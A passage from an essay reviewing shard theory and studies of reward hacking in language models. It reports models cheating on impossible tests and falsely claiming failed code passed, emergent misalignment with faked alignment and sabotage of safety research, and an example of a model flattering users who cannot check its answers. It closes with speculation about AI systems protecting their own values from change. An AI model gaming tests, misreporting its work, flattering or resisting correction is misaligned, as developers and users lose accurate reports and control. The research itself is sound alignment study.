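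Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to separate three situations. If the model's preference between answers ranks the cases well, the knowledge has reached the output and the threshold is wrong. If only a probe ranks them well, the model has the knowledge but its output doesn't reflect it. If neither does, there is no sign of the knowledge. In their largest model, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the model's preference, so the output already reflected almost all the knowledge the probe could detect. A misplaced threshold is a fault, but it doesn't imply that the model wanted something else.

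In other cases, what a model knows does not seem to reach its output. According to *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), models can distinguish invented names from real ones perfectly by the fifth layer, yet they still make up facts about the invented ones. The paper reports that strengthening the direction that detects invented names barely changes this behaviour, and can make it worse, because a mechanism that copies the name overwhelms the signal. A different direction, associated with refusing, changes the behaviour but is poor at detecting invented names.

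The models had the same gap before any instruction training, so reward hadn't made them stop acting on the concept. They had learned it through prediction, and nothing had yet connected it to holding back. Shard theory allows for this, so a concept that a model represents but doesn't use is not by itself evidence that reinforcement has tied the model's values to a proxy.

A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence too. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers tried to push agents towards a chosen action just before they decided. Steering along a direction associated with that action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, as often as steering along a random one. Replacing all of the activity at the chosen point over the last 12 tokens of reasoning succeeded in 20.8%. The relevant information was apparently there, but not in the single direction tested. On medical questions,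 *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that 88% of the signal targeted for steering overlapped with activity the model needed for the task.

A probe may have found only part of a larger representation, the rest of which does influence the model's choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) argues that the gap would remain even then, because a model that holds an accurate, easily readable estimate but doesn't make full use of it when acting has failed to turn knowledge into action, whatever the internal reason. The paper adds that the same gap appears for beliefs the model has already put into words. This is a fair defence of the gap's existence, but it doesn't help much with motive, because researchers still have to find the representation that drives the choice.

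### When the intended value loses

A model may also have the intended value, but something stronger outweighs it in a particular situation, as approval did in the two-concept policy. The same may be true of a language model that behaves well in most conversations but cheats when its tests are impossible to pass.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues come closest to testing this directly in *Breaking Bad* (2026). They had models write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going either well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They then took the difference in average activations between the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call task badness. In Qwen3.6-27B, activity along this direction rose for about ten turns before the model cheated on impossible coding tasks, and fell soon afterwards.

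They then steered the model on a task with contradictory tests that it had been told not to modify. Without steering, it cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut this to 39%, while steering with a random direction did not change the rate. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, and in the runs where it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. On a second task, where the model normally cheated 41% of the time, adding task badness raised the rate to 87%.

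When the researchers doubled the amount they subtracted, the model stopped cheating altogether. It stopped because, as with the hidden cheese, the intervention kept it from detecting what it would have reacted to, in this case its own failure. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that its solution had passed, even right after reading that it had failed. This version would still have looked better to someone who measured only the cheating rate.

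The moderate dose avoids that problem, so it is good evidence that the model's choice can change while its knowledge of the situation stays the same. It is less clear how far task badness explains ordinary cheating. Even this dose was about ten times the natural rise in task badness before a cheat, and the results varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, runs that failed honestly showed as much task badness as runs that ended in cheating. In Gemma, steering made no difference on a task with unclear instructions about whether opening a competitor's file was allowed.

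The experiment also changed the pressure to cheat, not the model's concept of what the user wanted. But once the pressure eased, the model quoted the instruction not to modify the tests and kept trying to solve the problem honestly, which would be hard to explain if that concept had no influence. Ozer and Nti's single sentence about the specification had a similar effect without any edits to the activations. In both cases, an intended value that is present but too weak for the situation explains the models' behaviour better than a missing one.

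## Training methods that aim the value at the intended concept

Contrast trials change what a system gets rewarded for, so they depend on someone recognising the bad cases. If shard theory is right, designers could instead leave the rewards alone and change what the system represents when it makes the rewarded choice, which should change what it comes to value. Turner tried this on himself by thinking about his careful work instead of John's compliment. Since 2025, researchers have tried several versions on language models.

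### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is the most tested version. Developers who expect their training data to teach a bad habit add an instruction that asks for the habit, train as usual, and then remove the instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model went on to use both in other conversations. They also trained it on the same answers with an instruction added. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

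The method also works on emergent misalignment, a more worrying problem in which models that learn a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without saying so, sometimes become malicious in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets that have this effect: insecure code, answers that exploit the way a task is graded, and eccentric tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment in each case, and the models still learned the narrow habit. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently. To stop a model from learning to cheat on tests, for example, they told it during training to hard-code the solution.

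The meaning of the prompt matters. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention them failed. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model to speak Spanish whenever the prompt called it Bob. "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as the plain instruction did. A second invented link, between the name Alice and capital letters, had a weaker effect.

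This broadly fits the prediction but is hard to reconcile with its simplest version, in which every active concept gains influence in proportion to its activity. The prompt makes the unwanted trait more active during training, so under that version the model should have learned the trait better. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves training with less to change.

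Fine-tuning on examples has the same gradient as a policy gradient method that treats every example as a success. Suppose a small policy decides whether to cheat on a coding task. The concept "this is cheating" is fully active and has a weight of −2, so the policy cheats 12% of the time. An instruction to cheat activates a second concept, "the prompt asks for this", which has a weight of 4 because the model already follows instructions. The learning rate and the advantage are both 1.

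| Training | Weight on "this is cheating" | Chance of cheating without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.00 | 12% |
| Ten rewarded cheats, no instruction | 1.97 | 88% |
| Ten rewarded cheats, with the instruction | −1.35 | 21% |

With the instruction in place, the policy is 88% likely to cheat from the start, so the factor 1 − π is small and each reward changes the policy little. When the instruction is removed, the policy still has most of its aversion to cheating, even after the same ten rewards. If the instruction is restored, it cheats 96% of the time.

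### From examples to rewards

Tan and colleagues only trained models to imitate examples. In the best-known test with real rewards, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on some of the company's coding environments. The models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Telling the models during training, through a system prompt, that cheating was acceptable did not stop the cheating, but it prevented this wider misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes this as the most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tried.

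Jose and Stastny reproduced the result in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests and used the prompt to describe some ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. The researchers then tested the models in scenarios such as one where an AI trading assistant can frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models trained with the permissive prompt behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

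*Countdown-Code* (2026) studied cheating in two small Qwen models. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt contained a sentence pointing to the loophole, and almost never without that sentence.

Other attempts have had less clear results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reported six training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in one line of the prompt. The model learned to cheat in all six, and the worst scores on two misalignment tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. But each prompt had only one run, and the misalignment rates were mostly low. A reply to a reader's question about Golechha and colleagues' post agreed that it was hard to say much about these runs.

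In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments. The models learned many ways to cheat without becoming malicious, so there was no wider misalignment for inoculation to prevent, though both models do become misaligned when they imitate bad examples. The researchers then tried the reverse of inoculation by telling the model, from partway through training, that cheating was evil and that it must never do it. If reward strengthens the motives behind an action, rewarding a model for cheating despite this warning might teach it to defy its developers.

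Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed. The models never mentioned the warning in their written reasoning. A shard theorist could say that the warning didn't affect their choice, so reward couldn't strengthen a tendency to defy it. That may be right, but Yudelson and Ivanov didn't check whether the models registered the warning without writing about it.

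Forbidding cheating had more effect in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), which trained four open models under prompts that ranged from asking for cheats to forbidding them. Forbidding cheats made them appear later and less often, but all four models still learned to cheat, and their reasoning often hid the cheat or presented it as legitimate. When questioned afterwards, one model still recognised the tricks as cheating but described its own use of them as a way of preventing cheating.

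### What the training prompt leaves behind

An inoculated model may still have the unwanted behaviour in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could pass the standard tests and still show the same broad misalignment as untreated models when something in the context triggered it. Tan and colleagues had seen signs of this when they found that a one-line prompt about the security of the model's code could bring the misalignment back, even though the prompt didn't ask for anything malicious. Shard theory allows for values that are active only in some contexts, but a developer would have to find those contexts before users do.

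Part of the effect may also arise because a model ties everything it learns to the exact prompt it trained with, so all of it weakens when the prompt changes. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and found that irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey or Venus, sometimes suppressed a large part of the unwanted trait. Even swapping one neutral system prompt for another between training and testing reduced emergent misalignment.

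Riché and Warncke also rewrote the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed wording. This usually brought back the trait they wanted to keep, but in most setups much of the unwanted trait returned too. They still think that when inoculation works well, it mainly acts on the trait it names. They can't say how much of the effect comes from the wording, because it varied so much between setups.

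They describe another way to mistake a failure for a success. If the prompt asks for exactly what the examples show, the model may already do it so well that it learns nothing from them. In the small policy, this happens when 1 − π is close to zero from the start.

Stopping a model from giving more weight to approval also doesn't make it give more weight to accuracy. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used questions about greatest common divisors in which the user makes a false claim, and inoculation rarely led the models to give the right answer.

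### Changing the concept inside the network

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced a more direct method called concept ablation fine-tuning. They choose directions in a model's activations that represent unwanted concepts and remove them while the model trains. This is closer to the subject of shard theory than adding a sentence to a prompt, because it changes the concept itself.

In the original two-concept policy, "this helps the person" is active at 0.4 during training and "the person will approve" at 1.0. To see what the theory would predict, suppose the designers instead hold the approval concept at zero throughout training and switch it back on afterwards.

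| Ten rewarded actions | Weight on "this helps the person" | Weight on "the person will approve" | Chance of helping in the training situation | Chance of helping when it brings disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts active | 0.84 | 2.09 | 92% | 22% |
| Approval removed | 1.68 | 0 | 66% | 84% |

The rewards are the same in both rows. Without the approval concept, the policy learns more slowly because it has only the fainter signal, but it learns to help whether or not the person will like the help.

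Removing a concept during training is less reliable in a real network. If approval already influenced the network's behavior before training began, removing the concept would only suppress that influence until the removal stopped. The direction chosen for removal might also capture only part of the concept, as the failed attempts at steering suggest, and training could continue to reinforce the rest.

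Chen and colleagues do the opposite with preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction during training. A post on *Inoculation prompting* describes preventative steering as a variant of that technique, and it too makes the unwanted behaviour less common once the steering stops. So a concept can be more active than usual during training and end up with less influence. The factor 1 − π can explain this, since the steering already produces the behaviour that training would otherwise have to teach.

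Restricting how training can change a model's weights can also alter the outcome. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model briefly on honest maths examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights moved. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with a loophole, allowing its weights to change only along those directions.

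Under ordinary reinforcement, the model was earning about 90% of the available reward within roughly 50 steps, mostly through the loophole. When the researchers allowed only one direction, the model had not reached that level after 400 steps. After two passes through the data, this restricted model scored 0.51 on tests without the loophole, while the ordinary model scored zero. The same reward therefore taught the two models different things. But nobody knows which concepts these directions affect, so the experiment doesn't show that the method kept a particular concept from becoming a motive.

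### Teaching beliefs before the rewards begin

Designers could instead prepare the model before reinforcement starts, which would add to the head start that Pope expects from pretraining. The developers of MiMo, a language model, tried this after early versions cheated on repair tasks by looking up the published fix. They wrote examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues correctly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that adding these examples before reinforcement improved the model's alignment. Inoculation can also be combined with this kind of early training. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found no measurable interference between the two in models with 6.9 billion parameters.

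Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn the inoculating message in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed convinced, as it defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after the same reinforcement, it was more misaligned than models that had received no inoculation, with average misalignment scores per run of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

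Shard theory suggests that the difference arises because a prompt puts the permission in front of the model every time it acts, whereas a belief learned earlier from documents may be inactive while the model is writing code. Another explanation, from Jose and Stastny, is that the documents may have strengthened the link pretraining had already made between cheating and bad character, while teaching the model to say the opposite.

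A second experiment supports their emphasis on learned links. They trained the model on documents saying that AIs that cheat on tests tend to base ethical judgements on consequences. Reinforcement that taught this model to cheat also made it give such judgements much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement had much effect alone. So rewarding one behaviour can also strengthen a trait that is linked to it only in the training documents. Perhaps the trait was active while the model cheated, but it had no obvious use in a programming task.

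### Giving the model reasons

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model holds on to its rules better when given the reasons for them. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave. All three constitutions contained the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The researchers included the last two because the original model had neither preference, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked.

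The first constitution gave no reasons for its rules. In the second, the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the pro-America rule. Under it, for example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on other countries trusting American systems. After training, the models nearly always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies. When the researchers asked why, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America.

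The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, a model earned reward for answering harmful requests written as maths problems, but lost reward for answering the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new maths-style requests, up from 8%. The models with constitutions had reached 60% by then and had caught up by step 120. These models still reached 65% when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts.

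The reasons made little difference to these results. Even the rule against harm seems to have mattered less than expected, because a model trained without it learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as the others.

The models could still recall their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. Each reward for a harmful answer would also have reinforced the excuse before it, much as Pope and Turner would expect. Showing the models the constitution again didn't restore their refusals.

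In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the models with constitutions learned to cheat. The reason for the rules again made little difference. But on simple writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, these models cheated only about half as often as the original model after the same training. Their character held up better in situations unlike those where training had rewarded cheating.

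Shard theory would predict a difference between the constitutions only if the reasons guided the models' choices. The third model could say that avoiding harm serves America, but it may have known this about itself without ever using it to decide whether to answer. American interests are also an odd basis for a rule against harm, since a model could sincerely care about America and see no conflict in helping someone use a stolen credit card. Rules based on concern for the people affected might produce a different result. The existing result also comes from a single small model, with one round of character training for each constitution.

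As Khursheed and colleagues note, earlier studies found that explaining the values behind rules makes models less likely to reinterpret the rules and can help good behaviour carry over to new situations. Those studies did not then reward the models for breaking the rules. Explaining the reasons may well help a model apply its rules to cases its designers didn't think of and still give little protection against a reward for breaking them.

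### Attaching motivation to a concept by hand

All these methods rely on the training rule to connect concepts with motives, but Byrnes has proposed connecting them directly. He imagines an AI built somewhat like a brain, in which a world model learns concepts by prediction and other learned circuits assess each thought. One circuit might estimate whether a plan is likely to lead to eating. An observer can learn something about the plan from its output, which also makes the plan attractive when the system is hungry.

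Designers could let such a system learn about the world and then look for its concept of human flourishing, perhaps by showing it the phrase and recording which parts of the system become active. They would then set the circuits that assess plans to rate those involving that concept highly. No labeller would judge the system's behaviour, so the system could not learn to value a labeller's mistakes.

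Byrnes himself calls the plan mediocre and has no proof that it would work. The system's concept of human flourishing would be a web of associations learned mostly from what people have said and written, so it might not give sensible answers in situations nobody has described. As the system kept learning and thinking, it could extend the concept in a direction people would hate. It might also have other motives that conflict with promoting human flourishing.

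Mini and colleagues did a very simple version of this with the maze agent, but it is much harder in language models, where the direction that detects a concept often doesn't control behaviour. Later reinforcement could also reverse this, just as it wore away the helping concept's initial advantage in the two-concept policy.

### Explanations that need no shards

The experiments give good evidence that the context of training changes what a model learns from the same behaviour. The claim that reward attaches motives to the concepts active during the rewarded choice goes further, and most of the results have other explanations. Prompting a model to cheat leaves less for training to change. The prompt also gives the model a fixed phrase to associate with the behaviour, which is presumably how a sentence about Venus can help.

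Another explanation is that a model draws conclusions about its character from its behaviour. Golechha and colleagues think that emergent misalignment arises when a model goes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Permission to cheat would block that step by giving the model an innocent reason for its behaviour. This also fits the experiment with ethical judgements, where the model acquired a trait it had read about in AIs that cheat. This explanation requires the model to have ideas about kinds of character, but it doesn't require each reward to strengthen the concepts active at the time.

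*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as a selection process. Patterns of thought gain influence if they lead to behaviour that training favours, and some are more likely than others before training begins. In this model, a motive can spread because it reliably earns reward, wherever it came from. *load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis* makes a claim much closer to shard theory's, that reward strengthens the motives that caused an action. This claim doesn't require a mind to consist of many separate shards.

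Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes a method that relies on motives more directly. Developers would try to choose which motive for cheating is most prominent when reinforcement starts, so that if faulty rewards taught the model to cheat, they would strengthen a fairly harmless motive instead of something like a desire for power. If two models cheated equally often during training but behaved differently afterwards because they had started with different motives, that would be better evidence than a change of prompt.

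Shard theory also needs a way to measure which concepts are active without relying on the experiment's outcome. Otherwise its defenders can explain any failure by saying the relevant concept wasn't active, as they could with the ignored warning, the invented documents and the reasons in the constitution. A stricter test would vary how active one concept is during reinforcement, keep the rewarded action equally likely, and then see what the model does when that concept and the reward favor different actions. Che and Wu's experiment with the payoff display comes closest, since hiding the display during training changed what the policies later pursued. But hiding it also removed information that helped the policies earn reward, so the concept's activity and its usefulness changed together.

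## Whether this is the old gap, and whether reflection closes it

The argument that the knowing–caring gap survives in shard theory relies on four claims:

1. Learning to predict gives a system many concepts that reward never ties to its choices.
2. When a reward does change how much the active concepts influence decisions, it strengthens some more than others.
3. Proxy concepts, such as a person's approval, accompany many of the same rewards as the intended concept.
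4. Training can leave a proxy with more influence than the intended concept.

If all four claims are true, a system can understand what people value and still act on a proxy when the two conflict. None of them requires a separate goal slot, and shard theorists already accept most of them.

Pope might qualify the first premise, since he thinks prediction already inclines a system towards what people want. But the conclusion still follows, because ordinary rewards can wear that inclination away, as they did in the two-concept policy.

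In *Shard Theory*, Udell predicts that every proxy a learner can represent will gain some lasting influence if it brings in a little extra reward. He therefore thinks it isn't hard to get a learner to adopt a particular proxy, as long as the designers make sure it adds to the reward during training. This is encouraging for the intended concept, but ordinary ratings may not meet that condition. If a model's estimate of approval already accounts for the scores it gets, also thinking about the user's welfare earns it no extra reward.

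The argument shows that the gap is possible, but not how common it is. To reject the argument, someone would have to show that training reliably gives the intended concept more influence than competing proxy concepts.

### Understanding as a tool for the proxy

A system driven by approval could still use its concept of human values all the time, because knowing what would be good for someone is often a good way to predict what they will approve of.

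Suppose a model picks whichever answer it expects to earn more approval, and estimates approval like this:

expected approval = pleasantness + (user's ability to check × helpfulness)

The model is choosing between an honest answer, rated 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for pleasantness, and a flattering one, rated 0 for helpfulness and 0.6 for pleasantness. If the user can fully check the answer, the honest one scores 1.2 and the flattering one 0.6, so the model is honest. If the user's ability to check is only 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.4 and the flattering one still scores 0.6, so the model flatters, even though its estimate of what would help hasn't changed.

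More knowledge can make such a model worse, because getting better at judging what users can check also makes it better at recognising when helping them won't be rewarded.

This version of the gap is also harder to detect than an unused concept, because the model's concept of helpfulness does affect its choices, though only through its predictions of approval. If researchers removed the concept, the model's answers to checkable questions would get worse, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the model had cared about helping. A better test would offer the model two answers that it expects to earn the same approval, only one of which helps the user. A model that cared about users even slightly would tend to choose the helpful one.

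### How it differs from the classical gap

Both gaps separate understanding from motivation, but they have different causes, and designers would have to deal with them differently.

| | Classical gap | Gap in shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The machine's goal is separate from its knowledge | Training gave a proxy more influence than the intended concept |
| What to expect by default | A gap, unless designers specify the goal correctly | It depends on which concepts accompany reward and whether training separates them |
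| Degree | The machine either has the intended goal or lacks it | The intended concept can have some influence and still lose |
| Context | The same goal applies everywhere | The gap can be narrow in one situation and wide in another |
| Remedy | Put the right goal in the slot | Change the rewards, the training situations or the concepts active in them |

The classical expectation draws on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent system can have basically any goal. On AXRP, Pope doubted this. He said that goals, as far as they exist, are almost always things that neural networks learn, and he was somewhat inclined to think that no process exists for aligning a system to an arbitrary goal. If he is right, a trained system is less likely to end up with a goal unrelated to anything in its training. But the classical remedy would also be unavailable, because designers would have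 no general way to install the goal they wanted.

Shard theory also allows values to attach to something better than what the reward measures. In the friendship example from CHAI, a friend's smile triggers the reward, but the person comes to value the friend's company. Bostrom's machine pursues smiles because someone made smiles its goal, but a machine that was only rewarded for each smile might come to value telling jokes or keeping people company, if those concepts were most active when it acted. A mismatch between reward and values is therefore not always a failure, which is why Turner objects to judging a training scheme by asking what would maximise its reward.

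The differences in degree and context make the gap in shard theory less extreme but easier to miss. A model may care about its users to some extent and show it in most conversations. A designer who confirmed this still wouldn't know what the model would do when helping a user meant losing that user's approval.

### Whether a bad binding is fatal

Turner and Pope treat a bad binding as a fault in training that designers can study and reduce. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner imagines a robot that is rewarded by mistake when it isn't approaching a diamond. This might slightly strengthen a habit of turning round near walls, but the robot would keep its interest in diamonds. He suggests that the comparable aim for human values is an AI that has really helping people as one of its goals, rather than one that perfectly maximises human values.

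Udell has a similar hope. If training produces some shards for human values alongside many alien ones, he expects the human-value shards to become "our representatives on the inside" and to bargain for what people care about as the system gets smarter. Even if they won only a small share of the resources in the part of the universe humanity can reach, that share would be enormous.

This works best for things that can be divided among shards, such as galaxies. But a model that tells a patient whether a lump needs a scan has to give one answer. If approval determines that answer, the patient gets no benefit from the model's partial concern for their health.

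Turner also thinks people show that imperfectly matched values can coexist. He told Wentworth that one person can like coffee and another dislike it without becoming bitter enemies. Wentworth replied that someone who likes coffee wants to drink it, not to fill the universe with it, so there is little to fight about. A model's desire for approval is more like a taste for coffee if it is active only while the model is talking to someone. But if the model makes long-term plans to increase approval, it has a preference about what the world should be like, which could conflict with what everyone else wants.

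Pope's preferred remedy is to reproduce the process by which people acquire values. On AXRP, he compared this to copying a painting. A photograph captures the image more accurately, but painting a copy may also reproduce things the photographer never thought to record, such as the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint. Copying the process might likewise preserve parts of human values that nobody knows how to specify. This is difficult with a language model because, unlike the baby with the juice, it already has concepts of approval and grading when the rewards begin.

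Wentworth thinks the older arguments still work with a little translation into shard theory's terms. The old argument was that an agent whose reward tracks some quantity X would optimise for X. The translated version is that if X has a short description in concepts the system already has, shards for X should appear quickly, and those that match X best should gain the most influence. Turner objects, as he did in the labelling dispute, that someone has to explain how the updates would favour the shards that match best.

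The translation is persuasive for a language model's grader, since the model can represent the grader and all of its training tasks involve one. It fails for the baby's sugar circuit because the baby can't represent that circuit.

### What the theory leaves unsettled

Turner conceded that varied tasks could all strengthen thoughts about reward. Lawrence Chan, who summarised shard theory in nine theses in 2022, went further. He expected training on such tasks to select against proxies that match the reward imperfectly and to favour strategies that aim at a representation of the reward itself. The same pressure would work against the intended concept wherever the reward departs from it.

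A reader pointed out that programmers don't want this and would design their training to avoid it. Chan asked how they would know when to stop. If they stop when a second measure looks good, they are selecting for the sum of two proxies. This could still help if the second measure is accurate where the first is wrong, but it won't separate approval from care if both measures come from people who judge answers by how they look.

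Leon Lang raised a different difficulty in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. Defining a shard as a set of computations that were useful for getting reward leaves out the useless computations that credit assignment also strengthens. For example, an agent might do something pointless just before a successful action, and the reward could reinforce both. Lang agreed that reinforcement learning produces shards, but found it hard to derive sensible, non-obvious and falsifiable predictions about trained agents. It is much easier to use shard theory to describe how an AI came to value a proxy than to predict which concept it will come to value.

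Like Wentworth, Lang thought many older worries could still apply when restated in new terms. He described an agent with a strong drive to explore, which learns that it has a reward register and becomes curious about setting it to a high value. Its curiosity must also suppress the thought that this would change its goals. The story requires eight conditions in all, and Lang thought them plausible enough together to take seriously. A commenter replied that designers need only show that such an outcome is very unlikely, not impossible.

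Charlie Steiner's *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) focuses on the choices designers would have to make. To train an AI to value people, they must decide whether to reward kindness to individuals or to groups, over what period, and how to handle ethical dilemmas. Different choices would produce different shards. If the training is too simple, the system may learn rules that don't refer to people at all. If the training becomes difficult too quickly, the system may learn a poor substitute. Steiner gives the example of a beginner who plays chess against Stockfish, a very strong program, and is rewarded for each piece captured. The beginner would learn to win pieces in the short term but not to win games.

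Turner replied that values might form so easily that designers wouldn't need to do much more, and that this could be true before anyone was able to know it. Steiner accepted the distinction but still thought that going ahead without that knowledge would fail, because people who don't understand which choices matter are likely to get some of them wrong. Steiner has the better case on binding, because the contrast trials in Turner's diamond story depend on someone knowing which concepts to separate.

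### Whether knowing and caring are separate

The argument so far depends on a distinction between how a system describes the world and what it values. Some philosophers question this distinction even for minds that learn from reward.

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that how a person divides up their options is part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Someone who asked "spicy or not?" might end up with a different meal. Aronowitz considers Masha ambivalent, because her old values survive in how she frames her choices. On the usual view, Masha has secular values and an outdated habit of thought.

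The argument depends on where these divisions come from. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to escape from hedge mazes. The engineer chooses the robot's reward first, then the simplest map that lets it earn that reward. The map reflects the robot's values but adds nothing to them. People's divisions also come from their culture, language and personal history. For example, French speakers watching videos are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event where someone changes direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb there. Since a person's current rewards can't fully explain these divisions, Aronowitz concludes that the divisions make their own contribution to the person's values.

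By this test, language models resemble people more than they resemble the maze robot. Before reinforcement begins, they learn from human writing how to divide up situations. If a model routinely sorted its possible answers into honest and misleading ones, the way it framed a choice would already partly reflect human values, even if it then chose the answer most likely to win approval. The gap between knowing and caring would then look more like ambivalence than indifference.

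But the same theory identifies another place where knowledge can fail to affect action. Aronowitz describes Hamza, who always picks the option that seems best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes. He knows that a window's coating matters much more to birds than the number of panes, but he doesn't use this when he plans, so he buys the wrong windows. A model could likewise value its users' health and know when symptoms need a doctor, yet compare only different ways of reassuring them. Rewarding it for the best reassurance would do little to correct this.

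Another of her characters, Zaid, doesn't care about birds at first. He spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he starts planning in his brother's categories, and Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds. So a change in understanding can give someone a reason to change their values, even without a reward. But Zaid could equally become consistent by dropping the categories. In the same way, a model that sorted answers by honesty but chose them by approval could become consistent either by coming to care about honesty or by no longer sorting answers by it.

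Inference may also change values more directly. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that the mind treats reward signals as evidence about "basic value", which is whatever the mind is trying to estimate and pursue, much as it treats signals from the eye as evidence about distance. In his example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less, without needing any new reward. Similarly, a person who learns that a reward comes from a stimulating electrode can discount that reward, as they would an optical illusion.

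A learner of this kind would not change its odds between two concepts when a reward fits both equally well. Suppose it puts the odds at 9 to 1 that reward is evidence of helping and not merely of approval. A reward for an answer that both helps and pleases is equally likely on either view, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many such rewards it gets. The two-concept policy instead moved further towards approval with every such reward.

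Systematic errors would still mislead the learner. Suppose it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that reward tracks helping rather than approval, and that a flattering wrong answer has a 10% chance of earning a reward if reward tracks helping and a 90% chance if it tracks approval. One such reward makes the odds even, and a second makes them 9 to 1 in favour of approval. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar case, in which basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, so the learner never converges on the right values. The learner could avoid this by working out that the signal is unreliable, but it would first have to consider that possibility.

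Policy gradient training doesn't weigh evidence in this way, although a language model might do so when it reasons about a particular answer. Whether that reasoning leads the model to care depends on what it already pursues. The person with the doughnut wants it less because calories matter to them. De Font-Reaulx also describes Kurt, who pursues holiness, and says that basic value can explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world is holy. A mind that pursued approval would fit the account just as well. If it learned that an answer would harm someone, it would revise its choice only as far as it expected to lose approval for the harm.

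### How shards might protect themselves

This could change if the system started to examine its own motives. Turner expects a capable system to learn about its shards while predicting its own behaviour. If you don't know that you always want pretzels when you walk past them, you'll wrongly predict you'll leave the house without eating any. Once a system can also predict how experience will change its shards, it can choose its experiences accordingly.

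Udell gives the example of someone who has an offer from a top corporate law school but dislikes their own egotistical streak. They expect the school to strengthen it, so they turn the offer down, even though the money would serve their other goals. In *Shard Theory*, he explains this as the other shards using their influence while they still have a veto.

Coordination can also make it easier to satisfy several shards at once. Turner's diamond-making AI has one shard for acquiring diamonds and another for looking at them. Without coordination, it might stop to look at a diamond and miss the chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere. Acquiring those first and looking afterwards would satisfy both shards better. Turner expects such coordination to end in a "values handshake", in which the AI rewrites itself to pursue a stable combination of its main shards' goals.

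He also argues that a shard wouldn't favor fooling itself. Suppose you look for the plan that would most convince you that you were spending time with your friends. You can predict that it would produce a vivid daydream and no actual friends. Your friendship-shard opposes this plan because it evaluates the plan by what would really happen. By the same reasoning, a system that values diamonds would avoid any change, including to its own values, that it expected to lead to fewer diamonds.

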